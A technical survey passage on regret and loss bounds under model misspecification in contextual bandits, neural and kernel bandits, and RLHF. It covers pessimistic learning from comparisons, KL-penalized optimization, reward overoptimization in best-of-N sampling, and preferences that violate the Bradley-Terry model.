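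*Single Index Bandits* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that a wrong link can make all existing algorithms for these models fail. Its ESTOR algorithm learns with an unknown increasing link, and its regret still grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. GSTOR, from the same paper, allows links that rise and fall, which would cover the timing example with x as the feature, but its regret bounds assume normally distributed features. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (2020) runs one copy of a bandit algorithm for each candidate link. If the true link is among M candidates, regret is of order √(MdT), so ten candidates raise it by a factor of about three. All of these methods still assume that the reward depends on the features only through one weighted sum.

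### Kernels and the norm bound

A kernel k(x, x') measures how similar two actions are, and the learner expects similar actions to have similar rewards. Two common kernels are the squared exponential, exp(−(x − x')²/2), and the Matérn family, whose parameter ν controls smoothness. At ν = 1/2 the Matérn kernel is exp(−|x − x'|). (Both formulas set the length scale to 1.)

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel contains all weighted sums f(x) = Σ c_i k(x_i, x), together with their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is

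‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j).

A function that changes sharply between similar actions has a large norm. Realizability here means that f* belongs to the RKHS and has norm at most B, a bound known to the learner.

For the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, the squared norm on the interval from −1 to 1 is ½[f(−1)² + f(1)² + ∫( f'(x)² + f(x)² ) dx]. The reward 1 − √|x| is outside the class for every B because its squared slope, 1/(4|x|), has an infinite integral. But flattening the peak where |x| < ε² changes the reward by at most ε and gives it a squared norm of about (1/2) log(1/ε) + 1/6. A norm of 1.15 is therefore enough to approximate the reward to within 0.1, and 1.57 is enough for 0.01.

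The squared exponential kernel is universal, meaning that functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Bogunovic and Krause (2021) point out in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that ε can therefore be as small as the developer likes if B is large enough. The B required depends on the reward. Functions with a moderate norm under this kernel are so smooth that low-degree polynomials approximate them closely, but such polynomials fit the peak at noon badly. Comparing the two errors shows that B must exceed 10,000 for ε = 0.1 and 10²⁵ for ε = 0.05. As ε goes to zero, the required norm diverges under both kernels, but at very different rates.

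### Information gain and the cost of a wrong kernel

An RKHS usually has infinitely many dimensions, so the bounds replace d with the maximum information gain,

γ_T = max over x_1, …, x_T of (1/2) log det( I + K/λ ),

where K is the matrix of similarities between the T actions and λ is the regularization parameter. The gain is large when the learner can keep finding actions unlike those it has tried. Up to constants, it is d log T for a linear kernel on d features, and (log T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential. For a Matérn kernel it is T^(d/(2ν+d)), ignoring logarithms.

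Bogunovic and Krause assume that some function in the RKHS with norm at most B stays within ε of f*. Their algorithm EC-GP-UCB computes a prediction and a width σ_t(x) for each action, as LinUCB does, using a Gaussian process. It then adds ε√(t/λ) · σ_t(x) to the usual confidence bonus, which is the kernel version of the wider radius for LinUCB. The widths of the chosen actions sum to order √(γ_T T). Multiplying by ε√T gives the last term of the regret bound, which is of order

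B√(γ_T T) + γ_T√T + εT√γ_T.

With a linear kernel, γ_T is about d, so the last term matches the linear case. Lattimore and colleagues' lower bound shows the extra factor is unavoidable in general.

No learner on a continuous domain can avoid a loss of order εT. Bogunovic and Krause give the example of a reward that is 0 everywhere except at one unknown point, where it is ε. A smooth function can stay within ε of this reward, but an algorithm almost never tries that exact point, so it loses ε in every round.

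EC-GP-UCB requires ε as an input, but a second algorithm, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, achieves the same regret without it, up to logarithmic factors. This version of phased elimination always tests the remaining action with the largest width, and it requires a fixed set of actions. For contexts drawn from a fixed distribution, Bogunovic and Krause run copies of EC-GP-UCB with different assumed error levels, much as Foster and colleagues do with SquareCB, but they eliminate a copy when its rewards are lower than its own bound allows.

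Neither kernel gives a useful guarantee for the timing example. Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, γ_T is about √T, so the term γ_T√T is of order T even without model error. Under the squared exponential kernel, γ_T is only about (log T)², but at ε = 0.1 the term B√(γ_T T) stays above T for tens of billions of rounds, and the error term is also above T.

Maran and Szepesvári improve the bound to order √(γ_T T) + εT, up to logarithms, for kernels such as Matérn kernels, whose eigenvalues shrink fast enough on small regions. Their algorithm divides the domain into regions, fits a separate model in each, and splits a region once it contains enough data. Model error widens a region's confidence interval only in proportion to the square root of the number of observations there. Because the kernel is nearly constant across a small region, the interval otherwise shrinks at about the same rate,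 so errors are not amplified across the domain.

In the timing example, the new bound is of order T^(3/4) + εT. With ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.04 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent is the same as for the slots because the small regions play much the same role. The algorithm takes both ε and B as inputs.

For data drawn from a fixed distribution, Maran and Szepesvári trace the amplification to the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which the fitting procedure can increase the maximum size of an error. If the eigenfunctions are bounded by 1, this constant is at most the square root of the kernel's effective dimension. For one-dimensional periodic kernels with steadily decreasing eigenvalues, it grows only logarithmically as regularization weakens. But they construct a kernel with irregular eigenvalues that reaches the square-root limit,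 so bounding the effective dimension alone does not rule out the worst case.

### NeuralUCB and very wide networks

A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs max(0, z), computes a piecewise linear function. About 20 hidden units can match 1 − √|x| to within 0.005, because most of the corners can be near the sharp peak at x = 0. A polynomial would need a degree of nearly 5,000 for the same accuracy. This flexibility makes networks hard to analyze, since the features change during training.

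Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, avoid most of this difficulty by making the network very wide. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, works as follows:

1. It predicts each action's reward with a network f(x; θ), where x holds the features of one action in its context and θ contains all the weights.
2. It computes the gradient g(x; θ), which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the prediction.
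3. It adds a bonus proportional to √( gᵀ Z⁻¹ g / m ), where m is the width of the network and Z accumulates the gradients of past choices. This is LinUCB's bonus with gradients as features.
4. It plays the action with the highest score and retrains the network from its initial weights, with a penalty for moving far from them.

In a sufficiently wide network, a tiny change in each weight is enough to fit the data. The gradients then barely change, so the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed kernel. This kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients.

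The proof considers only the TK feature vectors that appear during the experiment, one for each of K actions in each of T rounds. If no two of them are parallel, their gradients in a wide enough network are linearly independent. Finding weights that produce all TK true rewards then means solving TK linear equations with far more than TK unknowns, which is always possible. Zhou and colleagues can therefore say they assume nothing about the reward function except that it is bounded. They require a width of at least order T⁴K⁴, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ units per layer for 10,000 rounds and three actions.

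Fitting the rewards is not enough for low regret, however. The bound is of order

√(d̃T) · ( √d̃ + S ), with S ≥ √( 2 hᵀ H⁻¹ h ),

up to logarithms. The vector h lists all TK true rewards, and H is the matrix of tangent-kernel similarities between the TK inputs. S limits how far the weights must move from their initial values to produce these rewards. Zhou and colleagues show that S can stay bounded if the reward function has a bounded norm in the RKHS of the tangent kernel. For arbitrary rewards it can grow with T. A norm bound therefore takes the place of realizability here, as it does for other kernels.

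### How the effective dimension grows

The other quantity in the bound is the effective dimension,

d̃ = log det( I + H/λ ) / log( 1 + TK/λ ).

This is the information gain of the tangent kernel on the contexts that occur, apart from the logarithm in the denominator and a factor of 2. Suppose the app runs for 10,000 rounds with three actions and λ = 1, and each input has similarity 1 with itself. If the 30,000 inputs fall into ten groups of nearly identical inputs, d̃ is about 8 and the term d̃√T is about 800. If all the inputs are unrelated, d̃ is about 2,000 and the term is about 200,000, which is 20 times the number of rounds.

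Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, turn this into a general objection. If λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H, then

d̃ ≥ TK log(1 + λ₀/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

The proof for NeuralUCB assumes that λ₀ is positive. If λ₀ also stays above a positive constant as T increases, d̃ grows almost in proportion to T and the regret bound grows faster than T. Deb and colleagues also show that an adversary can choose rewards in advance that make the bound at least proportional to T. The same applies to NeuralTS, the Thompson sampling version. These results concern the bounds and do not show that either algorithm performs badly.

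The usual defense is that the effective dimension d̃ depends on the data. Zhou and colleagues say it grows only logarithmically with T in several special cases, and *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) adds that it can be bounded in various settings. Both statements predate the objection but are compatible with it. If contexts keep filling the same low-dimensional region, they become more similar and λ₀ shrinks toward zero, so d̃ need not grow in proportion to T.

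Even when the effective dimension grows more slowly, it may still grow too fast for the guarantee to be useful. If each time in the timing example is represented as a point on a 24-hour dial, the i-th largest eigenvalue of a ReLU network's tangent kernel falls roughly as 1/i². The effective dimension is then about √T, as for the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. This makes d̃√T again of order T, so the guarantee is useless even though the problem has a single input that 20 hidden units can handle.

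Deb and colleagues propose NeuSquareCB, which uses a wide network as the online regression oracle in SquareCB. They claim regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, for any reward function with values between 0 and 1 and adversarially chosen contexts, with no effective dimension in the bound. This cannot be true in general. Suppose each round's contexts are unlike any earlier ones, and a separate coin toss, made in advance, decides which of two actions is worth 1 and which is worth 0. Every learner then has expected regret of 0.5 per round, although a wide network can fit all the rewards afterwards. The theorem as stated covers this case, so it must need another condition connecting new contexts to old ones.

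In their experiments, they ran networks with 100 hidden units on six classification datasets and, every 500 rounds, increased the share of the class on which the learner had done worst. Over 20 runs, NeuFastCB, a related algorithm with a different loss, consistently had lower regret than NeuralUCB and the other earlier methods. These results are separate evidence from the proofs, because the runs left out the random perturbation of the network's output that the proofs use and the networks were far narrower than the theory requires.

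### Eluder dimension

The eluder dimension, which appeared in Van Roy and Dong's reply to the linear lower bound, lets us analyze general classes without a kernel. An action is independent of earlier actions at scale α if some f in F differs from f* by more than α on that action, while the squared differences on the earlier actions sum to at most α². Data on the earlier actions can therefore leave the new action's reward undetermined. The eluder dimension at scale α is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, at scale α or some larger scale.

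When f* ∈ F, an optimistic algorithm that keeps every function consistent with its data has regret of order √(d_E T log|F|), where d_E is the eluder dimension of F. For d-dimensional linear classes, d_E is about d. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) explains that d_E can also be bounded for generalized linear models whose link slope is bounded away from zero. *Eluder dimension* (2026) proves a lower bound for generalized linear models that depends on the ratio of the link's slope at zero to its slope farther out.

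ReLUs violate the slope condition because they are flat for negative inputs. In a set of directions where no two have an inner product above 0.5, each direction w defines a neuron max(0, ⟨w, a⟩ − 0.5) that is positive at w and zero at all the others. If the true reward is zero everywhere, trying one direction reveals nothing about the next. Such a set can contain exponentially many directions in d, so the eluder dimension also grows exponentially with d, even for one neuron. Foster and Rakhlin call this a bit disappointing in their lecture notes, but add that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic and that a different algorithm does better on this class.

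*Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives algorithms with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, without any assumption on the effective dimension. But it requires the true reward to be a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which is realizability in its original form. The theorem does not cover the reward 1 − √|x|, whose slope is unbounded near noon, even though the approximation error is only 0.005.

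*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) extends the wide-network approach to dueling bandits, in which the learner picks two actions and observes only which one a person prefers. It trains a network on these preferences with a logistic-type loss and derives a confidence interval for the difference in reward between any two actions, which is valid if the network is wide enough. A wide network removes limits on the shape of the reward function, but the method still assumes that a reward function underlies the preferences.

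## How RLHF guarantees use realizability and how they degrade

A bandit learner can collect more data where its predictions are uncertain, but an RLHF developer often has to choose a policy using only comparisons collected before training. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give the standard analysis of this offline problem. They assume that the reward class contains the true reward function and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

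### Maximum likelihood from comparisons

The analysis assumes that the true score is a linear function of d known features, r*(x, y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, y)⟩. For a language model, the features are usually the outputs of the pretrained network with its last layer removed, so the developer only fits one weight per feature.

Let z_i be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i. Under Bradley-Terry, the first response wins with probability σ(⟨θ*, z_i⟩), so maximum likelihood is logistic regression on these differences. Let Σ be the average of z_i z_iᵀ over the n comparisons. This matrix measures how much data there is in each direction, as V_t does in LinUCB. If Σ is invertible, then with high probability

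√( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) ) ≤ R, where R is of order (1/κ) √(d/n).

The number κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible score gaps. If no gap exceeds 2, 1/κ is about 9.5. If gaps can reach 10, it is about 22,000, because labelers then nearly always agree, and their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. (Zhu and colleagues compute κ from the largest score instead of the largest gap, which can be twice as big. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use the gap.)

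### Greedy and pessimistic policies

Picking the response with the highest estimated score can fail even when R is small. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which this greedy policy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n > 1.

A simpler example has one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare A with B many thousands of times, but C with B only once. C wins that one comparison with probability 0.5. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts C's score as far above B's as the model allows, so the greedy policy picks C and loses 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.5, and more comparisons between A and B do not reduce it.

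Pessimistic maximum likelihood instead judges each policy by the lowest average score that any θ within distance R of the estimate gives it. It measures scores relative to a common response, here B, because comparisons only reveal differences. In these units, a policy's lower estimate is its estimated score minus R times a width,

w(π) = √( uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u ), where u is the average of φ(x, y) under π minus the features of the common response.

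With n comparisons in total, the width is about 1 for always answering A and about √n for always answering C. Since R shrinks as 1/√n, the deduction goes to zero for A but not for C.

The proof that this works has three steps:

1. If θ* is within distance R of the estimate, no policy's lower estimate exceeds its true score.
2. The chosen policy has the highest lower estimate, so its true score is at least the lower estimate of the optimal policy π*.
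3. The lower estimate of π* is at most 2R·w(π*) below its true score, so the loss is at most 2R·w(π*).

The bound does not depend on the width of the chosen policy, so the data only need to cover one good policy. If w(π*) ≤ Λ, the loss is of order Λ√(d/n) for a fixed κ. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order in the worst case under both of their assumptions.

Pessimism is hard to compute exactly for neural reward models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for deviating from the reference policy acts as a substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

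### Two uses of realizability

At θ*, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the sum of (label_i − σ(⟨θ*, z_i⟩)) z_i, where the label is 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. Each term has mean zero given z_i only if σ(⟨θ*, z_i⟩) is the true probability that the first response wins. That requires a linear score and a logistic link between scores and choices.

The link can fail even when the score is exactly linear. Suppose labelers accidentally mark the wrong answer 10% of the time. Score gaps of 1, 2 and 3 then produce win rates of 68%, 80% and 86% instead of 73%, 88% and 95%. The log-odds of the noisy win rates are 0.78, 1.42 and 1.83. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 2.19 instead of 1.83.

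Suppose instead that some linear score predicts the win probabilities on the compared pairs with a root-mean-square error of ζ. The same proof then gives a radius of order

(1/κ) ( √(d/n) + ζ ).

With 100 features, the sampling term √(d/n) falls to 0.01 after a million comparisons. If ζ is also 0.01, more data can at most halve the radius. For score gaps of at most 2, the remaining error is about 0.1, and the bound multiplies this error by the width of π*.

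The proof uses the linear score again when it converts an error in θ into an error in a policy's average score. This step can fail even if ζ is zero. Suppose the data contain only comparisons between 100-word and 200-word answers, and the longer ones win 73% of the time. A reward model with length as its only feature fits this exactly by giving one point per 100 words, so it predicts that a 400-word answer is 3 points better than a 100-word one. After a million comparisons, the standard error of that prediction is only about 0.007, so the pessimistic policy still chooses 400 words. If people find 400-word answers 1 point worse than 100-word ones, the policy scores 2 points lower than it would with 200-word answers.

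Pessimism does not help here because the width measures coverage in feature space, and a 400-word answer lies in the same direction as the data. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) also measures coverage this way. It assumes a linear reward and uses a relative condition number, which compares how much the responses of two policies vary in each direction. Coverage in feature space is informative about new responses only if the reward is a function of those features in the assumed form. A stricter measure is the density ratio, the probability of a response under the policy divided by its probability in the data, which is infinite for the 400-word answer.

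Recent work still relies on the linear assumption. Latham and Moharrami assume a linear reward for each group and maximize one group's average score while guaranteeing a minimum for another. They point out that fitting a linear layer on top of a neural network does not establish realizability, and that more preference data may not eliminate the approximation error.

### Choosing which responses to compare

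In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner chooses which actions to compare. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) uses a class F of functions f(x, a, b) that predict the probability that a beats b minus the probability that b beats a. Realizability means that F contains the true function f*. The paper does not assume scores or a link function.

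Since F can include preferences with no best action, the learner's regret is defined by how well the best reply to its action probabilities would do against them. If A, B and C beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, a learner that picks each with probability one third has zero regret.

Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, adapts SquareCB. It draws both actions independently from probabilities p, chosen so that every action i satisfies

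( predicted margin of i against p ) + 2/( γ p(i) ) ≤ 5K/γ.

An action with a high predicted margin must therefore have a high probability. The rest of the proof follows SquareCB's, with 5K/γ in place of 2K/γ, and uses f* ∈ F at the same step. Regret is then at most √(5KT · Reg_Sq(T)), which is of order √(KT log|F|) for a finite class.

If the closest function in F is off by at most ε everywhere, the regret bound gains a term of ε√(5K) · T, for the same reason that SquareCB's bound gains its extra term. If win probabilities are accurate to within 0.025, ε is 0.05, and with three actions the extra term is about 0.19 per round.

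Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without realizability, no learner can guarantee that this kind of regret grows more slowly than T. A learner can still compete with the best policy in a fixed class, for example by running two copies of EXP4 against each other, but this is too slow to run for most classes. Efficient agnostic algorithms for ordinary bandits estimate the regret of every policy, and doing this with duels would itself cause large regret. The existing proof technique therefore fails for duels, though another efficient algorithm could still exist.

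### Greedy sampling with a KL penalty

The objective J, which penalizes departures from the reference policy, changes the problem considerably. Wu and colleagues show that a learner can then do without both exploration bonuses and pessimism. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. It draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and asks a labeler which is better.
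2. It refits the reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood.
3. It sets the next policy π̂ to the optimum for that model, so that π̂(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp( r̂(x, y)/β ).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, no such policy can give a response more than e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy, or less than e^(−1/β) times. The learner therefore never stops sampling a response that the reference policy produces. The loss is also quadratic in the reward error. Substituting the closed form of π* into J gives

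J(π*) − J(π̂) = β KL(π̂, π*),

which for small errors is roughly the variance of r̂ − r* divided by 2β. Halving the error therefore reduces the loss to a quarter. The squared error falls roughly as 1/t, and summing over rounds gives regret of order log T instead of √T.

The full bound is of order e^(1/β) d_E log(|F|T), where d_E is an eluder dimension for score differences. It holds when a finite class F contains r*, prompts come from a fixed distribution, and the learner can use the closed-form policy exactly.

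The factor e^(1/β) can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed when β is small. Wu and colleagues also give an explicit offline sample size for comparisons drawn from the reference policy. With 1,000 candidate reward functions and a 5% chance of failure, a loss of at most 0.01 requires about 119,000 comparisons at β = 1 and about 78 trillion at β = 0.1. Their simulations use only β = 1, where greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with exploration bonuses.

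### How much a wrong reward model can cost

Suppose that the reward class does not contain r*, and that the developer has unlimited data. Let e = r̂ − r* be the remaining error. The learned policy π̂ maximizes the objective with r̂ in place of r*, so π* cannot score higher on that objective. The KL penalties are the same whether J uses r̂ or r*, so they cancel, leaving

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[ e ] − E_π*[ e ].

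Reward model error is harmful when the model overrates the responses of π̂ relative to those of π*. An error that is equal for all responses to a prompt does no harm. Shi and colleagues bound the loss by the largest error in any score difference, so their bound is small only if the reward model's score differences are accurate everywhere.

A fit to comparisons is only accurate on average, so a more useful bound needs coverage. Suppose that for each prompt, the data contain two responses drawn independently from a distribution μ. Let Δ be the root-mean-square error of r̂ in the score difference between them. Let C be the average of (π*/μ)² over responses drawn from μ, and let C' be the same quantity for π̂. C is 1 if π* equals μ, and 10 if π* is μ restricted to a tenth of the responses. If C and C' hold for every prompt, weighting each pair by its density ratios and applying Cauchy-Schwarz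 gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C C') · Δ.

If C = C' = 10 and Δ = 0.05, this bound allows a loss of 0.5, however large the sample. It is somewhat pessimistic, because it treats the errors on different pairs as unrelated. Both errors come from the same function e, so we can subtract the two density ratios before applying Cauchy-Schwarz, which gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √( (C + C')/2 ) · Δ.

This is 0.16 in the example, and a reward model can reach it. Suppose that 10% of the answers in the data are concise, 10% are padded, and the rest are worse than both. The reward model underrates concise answers by 0.079, overrates padded ones by 0.079, and is right about the rest, so Δ is 0.05. If concise answers are really better than padded ones by just under 0.158, the reward model slightly prefers padded ones. With a very small β, the learned policy gives only padded answers and loses almost 0.158.

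*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a bound of similar form for sequences of decisions. The bound multiplies the error in score differences by the square root of a coverage coefficient and adds a separate approximation term.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They take an imperfect reward model as given, so the result applies whether its error comes from misspecification or too little data. If the model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is ε and the comparator's coverage is C ≥ 16, then for every algorithm there is a case with a loss of at least (1/4) ε√C. At ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.05 for C = 16 and 0.125 for C = 100. They also give an algorithm that achieves this order of loss. Its upper bound does not depend on the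 learned policy's coverage C', which can be much larger than C.

### Reward overoptimization

The learned policy's coverage depends on optimization, which moves the policy toward responses with high predicted scores. Some of these responses are good, but others score highly because the reward model overestimates them. Stronger optimization lets the policy concentrate on rarer responses.

For example, best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest predicted score. Suppose 1% of responses are confident nonsense with a true value of 0, but the reward model scores them 1. It scores the rest correctly, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9.

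| N | Chance of returning nonsense | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As N increases, the predicted score keeps rising, while the true score peaks at about N = 10 and then falls. This pattern is called reward overoptimization. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a publicly available reward model and measuring accuracy as the true score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), describes a similar curve as a policy moves further from its reference.

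Partial coverage means that the data cover the optimal policy, while global coverage means that they cover every policy. Partial coverage keeps C small but not C'. A developer who simply maximizes r̂ therefore needs either global coverage or a restriction on the learned policy.

### What the KL penalty limits

With scores between 0 and 1, the penalty limits every density ratio to e^(1/β), so it also limits C'. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, a similar argument to the one for greedy sampling bounds the loss from misspecification. The loss is at most the largest variance of e, over policies between π* and π̂, divided by 2β. Each of these variances is at most e^(1/β) times the variance under the reference policy, which is Δ²/2. Hence

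J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ e^(1/β) Δ² / (4β).

The next table evaluates this for Δ = 0.05. The last column uses the earlier example, in which the reference policy gives the better of two answers 10% of the time and their scores differ by 1.

| β | Largest density ratio | Bound on the loss | Better answers under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.002 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.009 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.46 | 94% |
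| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 1 | almost 100% |

A penalty strong enough to give a useful guarantee also keeps the policy close to where it started. At β = 0.1, the bound is larger than the whole range of scores, so it guarantees nothing.

If reward scores are unbounded, keeping the KL divergence small does not necessarily prevent overoptimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the reward error is light-tailed, meaning large errors quickly become rare, optimal policies under a weaker KL penalty can achieve arbitrarily high true value. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high predicted reward but are no better than the reference policy.

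This is because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. If 1% of a policy's responses have an error above 1,000, those errors add at least 10 to its average predicted reward.

- If the reference policy produces errors above M with probability 1/M³, such responses have a probability of one in a billion. The KL divergence is only 0.15.
- If the probability is e^(−M), the same change requires a divergence of about 9.9.

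In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can also add 10 to its average learned reward by giving responses with a reward error above a million once in 100,000 times. The divergence is then only 0.0003, so no fixed β makes the penalty outweigh the gain.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

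The method of Huang and colleagues instead penalizes the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared density ratio minus 1. In the heavy-tailed example with errors above 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15 but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. By Cauchy-Schwarz, limiting the chi-squared divergence also limits how much reward error a policy can exploit, provided the error has finite variance under the reference policy. Their method applies this penalty when choosing among N sampled responses, and its performance doesn't degrade as N increases.

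### Which bounds are tight

An upper bound on the loss limits how large it can be, but only a matching lower bound shows that the loss can be that large. The table omits constants and, for KL-penalized learning, logarithmic factors other than log T.

| Setting | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Offline comparisons, linear reward and Bradley-Terry correct | Λ√(d/n) | Same order (Zhu and colleagues) |
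| Duels, f* in a finite class F | √(KT log\|F\|) | Optimal order, according to Saha and Krishnamurthy |
| Duels, closest function in F off by ε | Additional ε√K · T | None given |
| KL-penalized greedy sampling, r* in F | e^(1/β) d_E log T | None given by Wu and colleagues |
| Given reward model with error ε, no KL penalty in the objective | ε√C | Same order (Huang and colleagues) |
| Two-stage RLHF, r* not in F | √((C + C')/2) · Δ | Reached when the policy simply maximizes r̂ |

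The example with padded answers shows that the last bound is tight for a developer who trusts the reward model completely, but it does not rule out a smaller loss for a method that uses the same comparisons more cautiously.

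## Preferences that no score can represent

The bounds for two-stage RLHF measure how far a reward model is from a true score r*, which exists only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### The triangle condition

For a fixed prompt, let f*(A, B) be the log-odds that response A beats response B, which is log( p/(1 − p) ) for a win probability of p. Under Bradley-Terry, f*(A, B) = r*(A) − r*(B). Around any three responses, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero:

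f*(A, B) + f*(B, C) + f*(C, A) = 0

Wills and colleagues also prove the converse. If this sum is zero for every set of three responses, you can pick any response as the zero point and score each of the others by its log-odds of being preferred to that one. These scores reproduce all the preferences.

The condition is restrictive. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n objects have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, while the model has only n − 1 free parameters. With ten responses, nine parameters have to determine 45 win probabilities.

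The clearest failure is a cycle. Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time.

| Pair | True win probability | Log-odds | Best Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.5 |
| B beats C | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.5 |
| C beats A | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | 2.542 | |

If each pair appears equally often, the scores that minimize the loss are equal. The three responses have identical positions in the cycle, so moving every score one place around it leaves the loss unchanged. Because the loss is convex, averaging the three rotated versions cannot increase the loss, and the average gives every response the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred in every pair, although labelers have a clear preference in each.

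Preferences can also violate the condition when everyone agrees on the order, as in the earlier example with win rates of 73%. Suppose 40% of labelers always rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 60% guess. The higher-ranked response then wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time in every pair.

| Pair | True win probability | Log-odds | Best Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.64 |
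| B beats C | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.64 |
| C beats A | 0.3 | −0.847 | 0.24 |
| Sum | | 0.847 | |

Given the first two rows, Bradley-Terry implies that A beats C with odds of (7/3)², or 84.5% of the time. The true figure is 70%, so the best fit gets all three pairs slightly wrong.

A different link between scores and choices could fit the second table. Fang and colleagues explain that a broad family of models based on score differences implies strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. The second table meets this requirement with equality, and a link that jumps to 0.7 for any positive score gap would reproduce it exactly. No increasing link can reproduce the cycle, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

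### Triangle-curl and the risk it adds

Wills and colleagues turn the triangle condition into a single number, the triangle-curl. It averages the squared sum over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons:

I(f*) = E[ ( f*(Y₁, Y₂) + f*(Y₂, Y₃) + f*(Y₃, Y₁) )² ]

The triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, apart from responses that never occur. When it is positive, it limits how well any score can predict labels. The theorem states this limit in terms of excess logistic risk, which is a model's average logistic loss minus the loss of someone who knows the true probabilities. For a class S of score functions, the smallest achievable excess risk is at most

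(1/8) · min over s in S of E[ (Δ_s − Δ_s*)² ] + (1/24) · I(f*).

Here Δ_s is the difference in score between two responses, and s*(y) is the average log-odds of y against a random response. The proof has three steps:

1. Of all possible scores, s* gives the differences closest to f* in mean square.
2. The mean squared distance that remains is exactly I(f*)/3. The remaining errors on the three sides of a triangle add up to the triangle sum. They are also uncorrelated, so the average squared sum is three times the average squared error on one side.
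3. The curvature of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so an error of z in the log-odds costs at most z²/8. Multiplying 1/8 by 1/3 gives 1/24.

We can check the bound on the cycle. If responses are drawn uniformly from A, B and C, three draws are all different with probability 2/9, and otherwise the triangle sum is zero. The triangle-curl is therefore 2.542² × 2/9 = 1.436, and the bound is 1.436/24 = 0.060. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0.7 adds 0.082 to the expected loss for each comparison of different responses. Two draws differ with probability 2/3, so the actual excess risk is 0.055.

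A lower bound of δ²/6 times the triangle-curl also holds when all true and predicted probabilities are between δ and 1 − δ. The next table compares the bounds for cycles of different strength, with δ set to the smaller true probability.

| Win probability in the cycle | Triangle-curl | Lower bound | Actual excess risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
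| 0.9 | 9.66 | 0.016 | 0.245 | 0.402 |
| 0.99 | 42.2 | 0.0007 | 0.425 | 1.76 |

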